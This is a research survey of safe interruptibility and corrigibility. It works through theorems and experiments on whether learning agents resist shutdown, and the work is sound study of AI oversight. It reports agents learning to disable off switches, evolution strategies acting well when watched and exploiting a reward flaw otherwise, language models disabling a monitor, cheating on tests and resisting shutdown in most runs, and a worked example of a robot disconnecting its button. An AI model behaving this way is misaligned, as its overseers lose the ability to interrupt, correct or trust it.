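An agent can also learn from interruptions of another agent. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the car behind. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is very close. Bob's car gets a small penalty for driving too close but gains more from the higher speed, so it learns to tailgate, and Adam becomes afraid to use his controls even though they still work.

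With several learners there may be no single optimal policy to converge to, so El Mhamdi and colleagues replace the test of optimality with two conditions. The agents must still try everything infinitely often, and how an estimate changes after a given state and action must not depend on the probability of interruption. Q-learning agents that see everyone's actions meet both conditions, but those that see only their own do not.

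Interrupting one agent can change what another learns, as a small game shows. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both receive a reward of 1 if their choices match. Suppose the second agent prefers 1 and explores 10% of the time, so that it picks 0 in 5% of rounds. If interruptions also force it to play 1 nine times in ten, it picks 0 in only 0.5% of rounds. The first agent's estimate of the reward for choosing 0 then falls too, although the game has not changed. El Mhamdi and colleagues solve this by signalling to every agent when any agent has been interrupted and dropping those steps from the record. Deletion works here because the signal depends only on how the agents' actions were chosen, whereas the earlier counterexample deleted episodes according to which state the agent had reached by chance.

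### The off-switch gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes the first well-known experiment on interrupting a learning agent. Its test environments are grids of at most 10 × 10 cells. In the off-switch environment, an agent has to cross a warehouse to reach a goal worth 50 points, and it loses 1 point with each step. The direct route takes 8 steps, but it passes through a cell where the agent has a 50% chance of being interrupted and held in place until the episode ends at step 100. A 12-step route passes over a button that disables the interruption.

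The direct route earns 42 points or loses 100, an average of −29, while the route over the button always earns 38, so an agent that maximises reward will press the button. Leike and colleagues measured safety with a second score, hidden from the agent, that counts only uninterrupted episodes. The direct route scores higher on this measure, with 42 points against 38.

Leike and colleagues trained two neural-network learners for a million steps each. A2C, an on-policy method, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as the theory predicts. But this worked only after the researchers changed Rainbow to update its estimate for the action the interruption forced ("up") instead of the action it had proposed ("left"). Otherwise it would have learned that going left often fails in that cell, and the interruption would have become part of the task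 again.

Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to whether an agent learns on-policy or off-policy, but Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that this distinction does not explain it. They studied a more general model in which any rule may replace the agent's chosen action, even a rule that depends on the agent's whole policy. They tested four algorithms in the off-switch environment and in a second environment that contains a bottle of whisky. Drinking the whisky earns a small reward but makes most of the agent's later moves random, so the agent has trouble reaching the goal.

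| Algorithm | Type | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Off-policy | No | Yes |
| Safe Sarsa ("virtual Sarsa") | On-policy | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | On-policy | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | On-policy | Yes | No |

Safe Sarsa leaves the switch alone even though it is on-policy. Langlois and Everitt conclude that what matters is whether the values an algorithm converges to account for changes to its actions. Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether methods that search directly over policies could easily be made safe. Evolution strategies, which are one such method, try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most reward, so they account for everything that affects it. An agent that ignores changes to its actions cannot learn to resist its operator in this way, but the whisky example shows that it cannot learn to avoid damaging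 itself either. A designer can handle both cases correctly by recording the whisky's random moves as events in the environment and the operator's interruptions as actions of the agent.

Langlois and Everitt also built a test in which a supervisor first simulates the agent, then aborts the real task if the simulated agent exploits a flaw in the rewards. Q-learning and Safe Sarsa exploited the flaw in both settings and lost reward every time. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt say the algorithms that got caught are arguably preferable, because they make the error in the rewards obvious.

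Later studies tested language models in the same gridworld. These models choose their moves from a text description, so the theorems about Q-learning and Sarsa do not apply to them. Gallego (2026) found in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* that Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the longer route that crosses the button when its instructions did not mention safety. When it received a warning after each step onto the button and could write rules for itself between rounds, it took the direct route in all three runs.

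A model can also get a good safety score by accident. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four models, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking had the best safety score, about 41 points, compared with −18 for GPT-5-mini. In its reasoning, Qwen misidentified the interruption cell as an item to collect. It moved straight into the cell and, when interrupted, treated the interruption as confirmation that it had collected the item.

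Other researchers train directly for indifference to shutdown. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained gridworld agents to collect coins efficiently while choosing at random how long to keep running. The agents did nearly as well as possible at both.

Even an agent that has not learned to resist interruption may act badly when it regains control. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated drones whose controller keeps a running memory of nearby traffic. While a pilot or safety system flies the drone, the memory keeps updating on manoeuvres the controller did not choose, and it becomes less accurate. Collisions became more likely after the controller regained control. The best of three redesigned controllers, which took the interruption into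 account when updating its memory, cut those collisions by 74% and flew no worse when nobody intervened.

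## A universal agent that can be safely interrupted

Orseau and Armstrong's theorem about universal agents concerns a modified version of the first-consistent-model agent, with the following cap on the probability that a press of the button works:

θ_t = 1 − 1/log(t + 1)

With this cap, the agent is safely interruptible in the weak sense in all deterministic computable environments. An operator may keep interrupting it forever, at any steps, and force any behaviour on it, and its base policy still becomes optimal on average, judged as if the interruptions had stopped for good. The definition allows a different cap for each way of interrupting the agent, but this one works for all of them.

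### Why the agent is not AIXI

AIXI cannot meet the definition, even if nobody interrupts it, because it stops exploring too early. The definition covers every initiation function, including one that is always 0. With that function, the agent is never interrupted, its history comes from its base policy alone, and the test becomes ordinary weak asymptotic optimality, which AIXI fails. Orseau and Armstrong cite this failure and add that AIXI's own standard, Bayes-optimality, depends entirely on the prior.

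None of this shows that AIXI would resist interruption. AIXI uses Bayes' rule to update the weight of each environment according to how well that environment predicts the observations and rewards given the actions, regardless of who chose those actions. Forced actions therefore give AIXI no false evidence about its task.

Lattimore and Hutter expected AIXI to become weakly optimal if it also explored in random bursts. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (2014), they later combined a Bayes-optimal policy with an exploring one and proved bounds on how much experience the combination needs. Orseau and Armstrong started instead from an agent already proven weakly optimal in every deterministic computable environment.

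That agent's guarantee assumes that it chooses its own actions, but an operator who interrupts it overrides some of those choices. The theorem shows that the guarantee still holds as long as enough of the agent's exploration is uninterrupted.

### Two changes to the agent

Orseau and Armstrong change the original agent in two ways:

- At step t the agent starts a burst of exploration with probability √(t + 1) − √t, which is slightly less than 1/(2√t), instead of 1/t.
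- The agent keeps the same model from the end of one burst to the start of the next, even if an observation contradicts it in between.

In its first million steps at the new rate, the agent starts about 1,000 exploration bursts instead of 14 and spends about 12,000 steps acting at random instead of 95.

It needs the extra bursts because a burst is useful only if it goes uninterrupted for long enough. Suppose that refuting a wrong model takes a run of τ particular actions, and that the operator presses the button at every step. The probability that all τ presses fail is about (1/log t)^τ. At the original rate of exploration, the probability of an uninterrupted run starting at step t would be about (1/t)(1/log t)^τ. For runs of three steps or more, these probabilities have a finite sum, so the runs would eventually stop. Orseau and Armstrong note that the original rate would require capping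 the probability of interruption at 1 − 1/log log t, which they call "unsatisfyingly slow". At the new rate, the sum is infinite for every τ, because √t outgrows every power of log t.

The agent keeps its model fixed until the next burst because the definition asks how the base policy would perform if the interruptions stopped. The agent's final model fits everything it sees while people keep interrupting it, but if left alone, it might soon see something that refutes the model. If it could then switch to another model right away, the consequences would be hard to bound.

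The drawback is that the agent may act on a model even after its observations have refuted it. At step one million, this may last about 2,000 steps on average. Orseau and Armstrong made this change only to simplify the proof, and they expect the theorem to hold without it.

### Following the final model

As in the original proof, the agent only ever moves down its list and never passes the true environment μ, so it eventually settles on a final model ν. Let π_μ and π_ν be the optimal policies for μ and ν, and let π be the agent's base policy. The gap in value then splits into two parts:

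V(π_μ, μ) − V(π, μ) = [V(π_μ, μ) − V(π_ν, μ)] + [V(π_ν, μ) − V(π, μ)]

All these values start from the history the interrupted agent has reached. The left bracket is the value the agent loses by acting on the final model instead of the true environment, and the right bracket is the value it loses by exploring. The theorem holds if both go to zero on average.

Exploration is the easier part. Once the agent has its final model, the base policy departs from π_ν only during bursts. With γ = 0.9, the same calculation as before shows that bursts change the value by more than 0.01 at no more than about 5.6% of the first million steps, compared with 0.07% for the original agent. By step 10¹², the share is below 0.01%. The cap θ doesn't affect this calculation, because the definition applies to the base policy without interruptions.

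Orseau and Armstrong's written argument has a small gap here. They use Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far above its average, to show that at any given late step the share of affected steps is very probably small. But the probability of an exception falls only as t^(−1/8), so this alone does not rule out infinitely many exceptions.

The remedy, from Lattimore and Hutter's original proof, is to check the share only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The probabilities of an exception at these steps have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many occur. Between checks, the share is at most twice its value at the next check.

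### Refuting a costly model

It remains to show that the average loss from acting on the final model, ν, tends to zero. If it did not, then, as in the original proof, there would be some ε > 0 and infinitely many t for which acting on ν loses more than ε at more than εt of the first t steps. At each of these steps, some run of a fixed length τ would refute ν.

An agent with m actions begins a burst at step t and completes this run undisturbed with a probability of at least about

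1/(2√t) × (1/log(t + 1))^τ × (1/m)^τ

The factors are the probability of starting a burst, the probability that τ presses in a row fail, and the probability that τ random actions are all the right ones. (Orseau and Armstrong's proof has 1/√t in place of 1/(2√t), a slip that does not affect the conclusion.)

For large enough t, (1/log t)^τ is larger than t^(−1/4), so each costly step up to t contributes at least a constant times t^(−3/4) to the expected number of refuting runs. There are more than εt costly steps, so the total is at least about a constant times t^(1/4), which grows without limit.

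The last step uses a version of the Borel–Cantelli lemma, under which infinitely many events in a sequence occur with probability 1 if their probabilities, each calculated from what has happened so far, add up to infinity. The agent would therefore complete a refuting run and discard ν, which contradicts the assumption that ν is its final model.

### What the button costs in time

With natural logarithms, the cap at step one million is about 0.93, so the agent ignores about 7% of presses. If the operator presses at every step, the agent ignores about 78,600 of the first million. The share of presses ignored falls to 1% only after e^100 steps, or about 3 × 10⁴³.

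At step one million, an interruption fails about once in every 14 steps. The agent makes a fresh random draw at each step, so three presses in a row all fail less than once in 2,000 attempts, and an operator who keeps pressing rarely has to wait long. Keeping the agent still is harder, because a robot that the operator is trying to hold motionless at the edge of a cliff would still choose its own action that often.

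The button slows learning much more than this. Suppose that five downs in a row unlock the lasting reward in the up/down world, and that the operator presses at every step and always forces the agent to play up. At step one million, the chance that the agent starts a burst and plays five undisturbed downs is

1/2,000 × 0.0724⁵ × (1/2)⁵ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹¹

or about 3 in 100 billion. Without the button it would be about 1 in 64,000. An agent that nobody interrupts can expect its first such burst within about 2,000 steps, while the constantly interrupted agent has to wait about 2 × 10¹⁹.

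These figures assume that the operator holds the button down continuously. If the operator instead presses it at one step in a hundred, chosen at random, about 95% of five-step runs are uninterrupted, and the agent learns almost as fast as it would without interruptions.

### Limits of the proof and limits of the agent

Some of the theorem's enormous numbers come only from Orseau and Armstrong's proof. For τ = 5, the inequality (1/log t)^5 ≥ t^(−1/4) takes hold only near step 10³⁹, but nothing happens to the agent at that step and it does not have to wait that long. The exponent 1/4 is merely convenient. The proof would also work with an exponent of 0.49, and the inequality would then take hold near step 10¹⁶.

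The proof also uses a conservative estimate of what it takes to refute a model. In the example with five downs and γ = 0.9, the separation lemma guarantees only that some run of 25 actions will refute the model, although five are enough. The proof counts only runs that begin with the first step of a burst, but a burst at step one million lasts about 14 steps, so a five-action run could begin at about ten of them. It also leaves out the possibility that the operator forces the agent to take the action that would expose the error.

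Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the cap could rise to 1 faster, but their proof allows it. The proof works for any failure rate that falls more slowly than every negative power of t, including e^(−√log t), which falls much faster than 1/log t. The table compares three schedules for a button that the operator presses at every step, again with five downs as the useful run.

| Chance of starting a burst | Share of presses that fail | Share at step one million | Step at which the share reaches 1% | Step by which the agent can expect a useful burst |
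|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t | 1/log log t | 38% | e^(e^100) | A number with about 15 million digits |
| 1/(2√t) | 1/log(t + 1) | 7% | 3 × 10⁴³ | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1/(2√t) | e^(−√log t) | 2.4% | 1.6 billion | 10⁴⁸ |

The last schedule makes the agent obey much sooner, but the agent then learns even more slowly under constant interruption.

No agent can go much further. Suppose that the failure rate falls as a power of t, such as t^(−1/4), which is about 3% at step one million. The chance that five presses in a row fail is then about t^(−5/4), which has a finite sum over all steps. If the operator always forces the agent to play up, then after some step the agent never plays down five times in a row. From then on its history is the same whether or not five downs would unlock a large reward, so no base policy can be nearly optimal in both environments. For any other power of t, a longer run gives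 the same result. The argument also rules out a button that works every time from some step on, so an agent that can learn every deterministic computable environment under constant interruption must keep ignoring some presses forever.

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues point out in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* that the need for long undisturbed runs comes from asymptotic optimality itself, so a better proof could not remove it either.

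The guarantee is only weak, on the other hand, because this agent is designed to commit to each burst in advance. Inq makes no such commitments, but Cohen and colleagues' proof that it is strongly optimal does not carry over directly to an interrupted Inq. The proof requires Inq to keep a fixed chance of completing an expedition as long as Inq can still learn from it, and a cap that rises to 1 drives this chance to zero.

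### What the theorem refutes

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gives the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play chess while it is off, so it should try to keep people from turning it off. The argument depends on the robot considering the games it would lose to future shutdowns when it decides what to do.

Orseau and Armstrong's agent never does this. Its models describe how the world responds to its actions, and an interruption changes the action but not how the world responds to it. The agent can therefore predict the world perfectly and still plan as if it will always carry out its own choices. *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contrasts safely interruptible agents, which are indifferent to changes in their policy, with earlier proposals for agents that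 are indifferent to changes in their goals.

So the theorem refutes the claim that any agent that can learn to act optimally in every deterministic computable environment must come to resist interruption.

One could object that the agent is not ideal, because it ignores future interruptions that affect the reward it will actually receive. An agent that maximised that reward would indeed avoid interruptions, as the interruption-optimal policy does in the two-state example. This is consistent with the theorem, but it means that the resistance comes from the agent's objective, which a designer can choose, rather than from its ability to learn about the world.

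The guarantee also depends on the learning algorithm. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes safe interruptibility as a limit result for certain algorithms, not a general property of deployed agents. Kim and Lee point out that AIQI, the universal agent without a world model, learns the returns of whatever policy produced its history. If an operator regularly interrupts AIQI, those returns reflect the reward it lost to the interruptions. It would then probably avoid the places where they happen, as Sarsa does.

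Finally, the result depends on treating an interruption as a temporary change of policy imposed from outside the environment. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the approach requires a state space containing neither the agent nor the shutdown signals. The objection holds for the agent, whose program lies outside every environment in the model, but not for the signals, because the initiation function can respond to a signal that the agent observes.

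Nayebi (2025) makes the opposite assumption in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* and reaches a negative result. Shutdown is an action that the agent itself can take, after which it never receives reward again. Another action lets the agent permanently raise its own reward. Nayebi proves that in a class of such worlds, no agent that maximises a single reward function can meet all five standard conditions for corrigibility, which include shutting down on request and not preventing people from asking. The two results are compatible because Orseau and Armstrong's agent never has to choose between its reward and a permanent shutdown.

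## What the interruption theorem leaves open

Anyone who wants to keep control of a capable machine needs more than Orseau and Armstrong's theorem about interruption. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. For an agent with a shutdown button they set five conditions:

1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
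2. It does not try to prevent the press.
3. It does not press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

The shutdown problem is to design an agent that meets all five conditions. The theorem comes close to meeting the first, because the cap on the probability of interruption rises to 1, and it is also relevant to the second, third and fifth. But it assumes that pressing the button changes only the agent's next action.

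### Interruptions that last or leave traces

Suppose an operator wants to switch a robot off for good. Holding the button down is unreliable because at step one million each press fails about 7% of the time, so the chance that a hundred presses in a row all work is about 1 in 1,800. Forcing a single action that cuts the robot's power is better, since only one press has to succeed.

The theorem implies almost nothing about a permanent shutdown, because it describes the limit of an endless history and every policy earns 0 after the shutdown. The robot therefore counts as optimal, just as an agent in a trap does, even if it fought the operator until the last step before the shutdown. One can still argue that the robot has no reason to resist the button press, because it leaves interruptions out of its plans. This argument fails if someone cuts the power at the wall. Reward then stops regardless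 of what the robot does, so a robot that can foresee this has a reason to guard the plug.

The same distinction matters for the warehouse robot that people bring inside when it rains. If the button makes the robot stand still and a person then carries it in, the robot learns only that standing still in the rain earns nothing, which does not count against going outside. But if the person picks the robot up whether or not it has stopped, being outside in the rain causes the loss. The best policy is then to stay in and sort boxes, and the theorem guarantees that the robot will tend towards that policy.

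The theorem also does not guarantee that an interruption is harmless. If the operator forces the robot off a cliff, the robot still passes the theorem's test after the fall.

Orseau and Armstrong leave open the case of scheduled interruptions, such as a one-hour shutdown at 2 a.m. every night, for which people want the agent to prepare. Suppose that a large job takes five steps and gives a reward of 1 at the end, while small jobs give 0.1 per step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the large job is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, against 0.41 for five steps of small jobs. An agent that ignores interruptions will start the large job even three steps before the shutdown. If unfinished work is lost, it gets nothing for those steps, where small jobs would have given 0.27, and it will do the same the next night.

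An agent that took the shutdown into account would avoid this waste, but it might also avoid the shutdown, as the interruption-optimal policy does. Orseau and Armstrong suspect that the problem needs a completely different solution. A partial remedy is to build the schedule into the task by rewarding only jobs finished before two o'clock. The agent then gains nothing by staying on for the following hour, but the designer has to know the schedule when writing the reward function.

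### A button that nobody looks after

In the theorem, the rule that decides when to interrupt is part of the agent, and nothing can break it. A real button sends a signal, and if the robot damages its receiver, the interruptions stop. The operator then loses control, but the theorem still holds because it covers every initiation function, including one that drops to 0 for good at that moment.

Exploration makes such accidents likely. Suppose the agent has four possible actions and some sequence of five actions would break the receiver wherever the robot is. A random burst begins with that sequence once in 1,024 times on average, and the agent starts about 1,000 bursts in its first million steps. If nobody presses the button, it would break the receiver about once on average in that time.

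Ordinary work can have the same effect. In the off-switch gridworld, Q-learning left the disabling button alone because it was off the direct route. If the button had been on that route, Q-learning would have crossed it in every episode. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a paper by Rubi Hudson, acknowledges that its own method has the same limit, since an agent may prevent a shutdown as a side effect without any incentive to do so. Hudson suggests adding incentives for cautious behaviour.

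An indifferent agent will not do any maintenance either. If replacing the receiver's battery takes one step that would otherwise earn 0.5, doing so lowers the agent's value by 0.05 at γ = 0.9, and the agent gains nothing in return. Soares and colleagues want a corrigible system to repair its safety measures, or at least to report that they have broken. They prove that an agent whose utilities have been adjusted to make it indifferent to its button will not give up any utility, however little, to keep its shutdown behaviour intact.

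Their example is an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machines stop on command takes slightly more effort, the agent leaves that feature out, however bad it would be for the machines to keep running after a shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong's agent would make the same choice. It does not plan for the button, so it has no reason to build a successor to escape it, but it would build one without a button if that took less effort. The operator's button overrides only the original agent's actions. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that their own design shares this weakness, because a mentor who takes over from the original agent may be unable to stop the successor.

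Hudson deals with successors by adding a penalty, large enough to outweigh any possible gain, for creating agents that are not corrigible. The proof assumes a known list of the actions that create such agents, but Nayebi shows why a complete list may be impossible to compile. One can write an agent that misbehaves only if a given program halts, so a method that could predict whether any agent, in any environment, will ever misbehave would solve the halting problem. Checking behaviour over a limited number of steps is still feasible.

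### A wrong reward function

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has chosen a correct reward function. Suppose instead that a robot earns reward for every box it delivers, and that the fastest route goes through a flower bed. The operator presses the button each time the robot reaches the flowers. The robot is designed to learn nothing about the flowers from these interruptions, so it walks through them again when the operator stops pressing the button.

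Someone has to change the robot's reward function to correct it. MIRI notes that allowing this change is a separate part of corrigibility from allowing interruption, though a working interruption does give people time to make the change.

Another approach is to let the agent learn from interruptions. In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, a robot's goal is to satisfy a human's preferences, but it is unsure what they are. It can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. Suppose that an action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, and that the human knows which. Acting is worth 0.2 on average and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.6, because the human blocks the action exactly when it is harmful. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 0.6 − e. This is less than the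 0.2 from acting when e is above 0.4, so the robot stops deferring if the human errs more than 40% of the time.

The result also depends on what each side knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when the person and the robot each have private information, giving either of them more of it can make the robot wait more or less often. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of a similar game between a person and an assistant, and requires that blocking a shutdown the person wants always be worse for the assistant than some alternative.

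Soares and colleagues doubt that uncertainty about goals is enough to make an agent let people stop it. Suppose designers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and let it learn what satisfies them. The agent might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, then resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people. Its uncertainty covers only the facts its designers left open, not the mistaken rule it uses to interpret them. The off-switch game avoids this outcome only by assuming that the robot is already trying to serve the human's real preferences.

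### The "play dead" argument

Ebtekar and Cohen raise an objection that applies even if the button never breaks and the agent never builds a successor. They consider an agent that plans as if no one will ever press its button. The argument can be set out in six steps:

1. In the agent's plans, a press has no effect on what it does next.
2. The agent can still learn how people behave, including what they do after a press.
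3. It learns that people expect the button to work and would scrap a machine that kept going.
4. Its best plan after a press is therefore to stop of its own accord, or "play dead".
5. Stopping earns less than working, so a press now lowers the reward that the agent expects.
6. The agent therefore gains by making a press less likely, for example by persuading people or acquiring power over them.

Suppose the robot earns 0.5 per step, γ is 0.9, and the operator will press the button once, one step from now. If the robot ignores the press, it earns 0.5 for one more step and people then scrap it, for a value of 0.05. If it plays dead, standing still for ten steps and then returning to work, the value is higher, at 0.9¹⁰ × 0.5, or about 0.17. One step before the press, the plan to play dead is worth about 0.21. Using that step to disconnect the button is worth 0.45, so the robot disconnects it.

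Without the third premise, the robot would leave the button alone. It would expect to keep working even when the button was pressed, for a value of 0.5, and disconnecting the button would only waste a step.

Orseau and Armstrong's theorem does not exclude this behaviour. If people do punish a machine that fails to stop, that is a fact about the environment, and by the theorem the base policy becomes optimal on average in the true environment. In the example, the optimal policy disconnects the button. The required cap even helps the agent learn the third premise, because some presses have to fail, and the agent can then observe how people respond. It learns nothing from being scrapped, since its history is then over, but it can learn from milder reactions, such as a person unplugging it for the rest of the day.

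The third premise is the weakest because it depends on what people do. An operator who responded to a failed press only by pressing again would pose no threat to the agent. But it is hard to guarantee that operators will stop there, because someone whose button failed on a dangerous machine would want to try something else, and an agent might infer this without ever seeing it happen. Ebtekar and Cohen expect their own agent to be more robust because it hands over control in response to an internal trigger, when it expects low reward, but they don't prove this.

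### Removing the incentive in other ways

An older proposal changes what the agent values instead of how it plans. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. This precaution only gives the AI a reason to seize the explosives, the detonator or the person, so Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the explosion happens.

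The adjustment has to be exact. Suppose that normal work is worth 10, that there is a 50% chance of a press, and that blocking the button reduces the value of the work to 9. If shutdown is worth 4, leaving the button alone is worth 7 and the agent blocks it. If shutdown is worth 14, leaving the button alone is worth 12, and the agent would rather make sure that someone presses it. Only when shutdown is worth about 10 does the agent do neither. Soares and colleagues therefore add a correction to the value of shutdown, recalculated for each first action a:

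f(a) = E[normal utility | no press, a] − E[shutdown utility | press, a]

where E stands for the expected value. With this correction the agent expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. It obeys a press, and it pays nothing to change the odds of one.

The correction can give an agent a reason to arrange its own shutdown after a bad outcome. Suppose a fair coin toss is worth 10 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so just watching it has an expected utility of 5. The agent could instead build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. If the button isn't pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10. The correction also gives the agent 10 if the button is pressed, so the agent builds the arm. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news and suggest that counterfactual reasoning might cure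 it.

Orseau and Armstrong's agent does reason that way. It supposes that a press would not change its actions, not that nobody will press the button. It predicts that if it built the arm, the arm would press the button, but the coin would still show tails and the agent would still get 0, so it has no reason to build the arm.

Hudson's corrigibility transformation takes up the more general problem of an agent that accepts changes to its goal, with shutdown as one such change. It has three steps:

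- With every action, the agent also chooses whether to accept or refuse any update that arrives, and refusing costs nothing.
- Its reward for an action is the value that the original goal would assign to that action if the agent refused updates, even when it accepts them.
- It gets a small bonus, δ, for accepting.

The agent receives this reward when it chooses the action, before anything happens, and it cares about no later reward. It therefore has no future income to protect. Applied to the scores in the off-switch gridworld, the transformation gives the following values:

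| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse shutdown | 42 | 42 |
| Direct route, accept shutdown | −29 | 42 + δ |
| Route over the button, refuse | 38 | 38 |
| Route over the button, accept | 38 | 38 + δ |

The best choice is now to take the direct route and accept the shutdown. Hudson proves that the transformed goal loses nothing compared with the original as long as no update arrives, provided the world responds the same way to both agents.

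Hudson also described such a goal in the prompts of three language models and asked them to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it detected cheating. Models that knew how to disable the monitor did so in 73% of cases under the ordinary goal and 1% under the transformed one. They cheated about as often under both goals, in roughly 90% of cases. The transformation made them accept oversight but did not correct the faulty reward.

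The "play dead" argument seems to threaten this method too, because the method depends on the machine being able to refuse without penalty. If people destroyed a machine that refused to shut down, and this was as bad for the machine as the shutdown would have been, refusing on the direct route would also be worth −29. The route over the button would then be the better choice under both goals.

Langlois and Everitt leave the agent's goal and reward unchanged and distinguish two ways it can evade a supervisor. It can move to places where the supervisor has less control, or it can avoid behaviour that triggers the supervisor where it is. Ordinary Sarsa learns only the first, because it accounts for future overrides but not for one that affects its current action. In their test with a simulated task and a real one, Sarsa chose the unsupervised simulation and exploited the faulty reward there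 for 1 point, although completing the real task as intended would have earned 2.

Q-learning learns neither, even if the supervisor inspects its whole policy before deciding. This allows a broader class of interventions than Orseau and Armstrong's, which depend only on the history. However, the proof requires finitely many states and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state.

### Thornley's theorem and a reply

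The philosopher Elliott Thornley published a theorem in 2024 that points the other way. An agent can leave its shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. Thornley proves that if the agent prefers what it predicts will happen without a press to what it predicts will happen after one, it will reliably act to prevent the press. If its preference is the reverse, it will cause one. The theorem has six assumptions:

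- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers a higher chance of a better outcome.
- It does not mind swapping one outcome for another that it likes equally well.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards.
- It does not care in itself whether it has interfered with the button.

Orseau and Armstrong's agent could satisfy all six conditions without interfering with the button. Thornley's conclusion requires the agent to predict different outcomes depending on whether the button is pressed, and this agent plans as if a press changes nothing. In the "play dead" argument, the difference returns because the agent expects people to punish it for carrying on after a press. It then predicts a worse outcome if the button is pressed, so Thornley's theorem applies.

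David Thorstad argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the theorem shows less about catastrophe than it seems to. A dog may want to eat something foul off the pavement, yet prefer to drop it once its owner tells it to. Similarly, an agent that would rather keep running may prefer to stop when someone asks it to, because the request is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. It may also prefer to stop because it respects people's wishes and so cares whether it has defied one, in which case the sixth assumption fails.

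Some evidence supports this. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad stresses that the experiment used a single task in which nothing terrible could happen. This also limits how reassuring the compliant models are. His reply depends on agents caring about people's wishes, and Soares and colleagues' drugging example shows how an agent could care about a distorted version of those wishes.

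Thornley's own remedy is to build agents with no preference between runs of different lengths. Carissa Cullen and colleagues used this principle to train the gridworld agents described earlier, which choose at random how long to keep running. Thorstad objects that such agents incur a "safety tax". If a short run yields one coin and a long run ten, an agent that picks each half the time collects 5.5 on average instead of 10. It still gets a perfect score on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness, which compares it only with the best policy for a run of the same length.

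The accounts differ most in what they assume about the agent and the people around it:

| Account | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and Armstrong | Correct reward; a press only replaces actions | Optimal on average, as if interruptions had stopped |
| Soares and colleagues' indifference | Exact correction for each action | Obeys the button, but may manage the news |
| Off-switch game | Agent shares the human's aims; human judges well | Agent waits for the human |
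| Langlois and Everitt | Finitely many states, endless exploration | Q-learning ignores overrides |
| Thornley | Six conditions on preference and planning | Agent resists if it predicts a loss from the press |
| *Corrigibility Transformation* | Refusal is free; accurate predictions | Agent accepts updates without losing performance |
| Nayebi's no-go result | A single reward; shutdown ends all reward | No agent meets all five conditions |

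### Why the no-go result does not contradict the theorem

Nayebi's no-go result of July 2025 concerns worlds where the agent can switch itself off for good or rewire its reward. After rewiring, the reward at every step is more than twice the largest genuine reward. Some catastrophic states in these worlds also give a positive reward. Suppose genuine rewards are at most 0.4, the rewired reward is 1 and γ is 0.9. Switching off is worth 0, pursuing genuine rewards at most 0.4, and rewiring at least 0.9. An agent that maximises reward will rewire and never choose to switch off.

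Nayebi observes that the proof carries over to the history-based environments that Orseau and Armstrong study. Both results can therefore apply to the same world, and they are consistent when they do. The agent's base policy approaches the optimal behaviour, which is to rewire the reward and never choose to switch off.

Nayebi requires the agent to *choose* shutdown, which a single reward that makes shutdown worthless cannot bring about, whereas Orseau and Armstrong let the operator choose. In Nayebi's world, the interruption policy could be the switch-off action, and a working button press would carry it out whatever the agent would have preferred. Nayebi's proof also includes no separate operator whose button the agent could block, so it does not show that an agent that ignores interruptions when planning would block such a button.

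Nayebi gets around the no-go result by replacing the single reward with five, for deferring to people, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Their weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a loss of deference. In a single round, the best policy is always to wait for approval. Whether such an agent avoids harm still depends on its overseer. Nayebi gives an example in which the agent meets the single-round conditions but does harm because the human approves everything.

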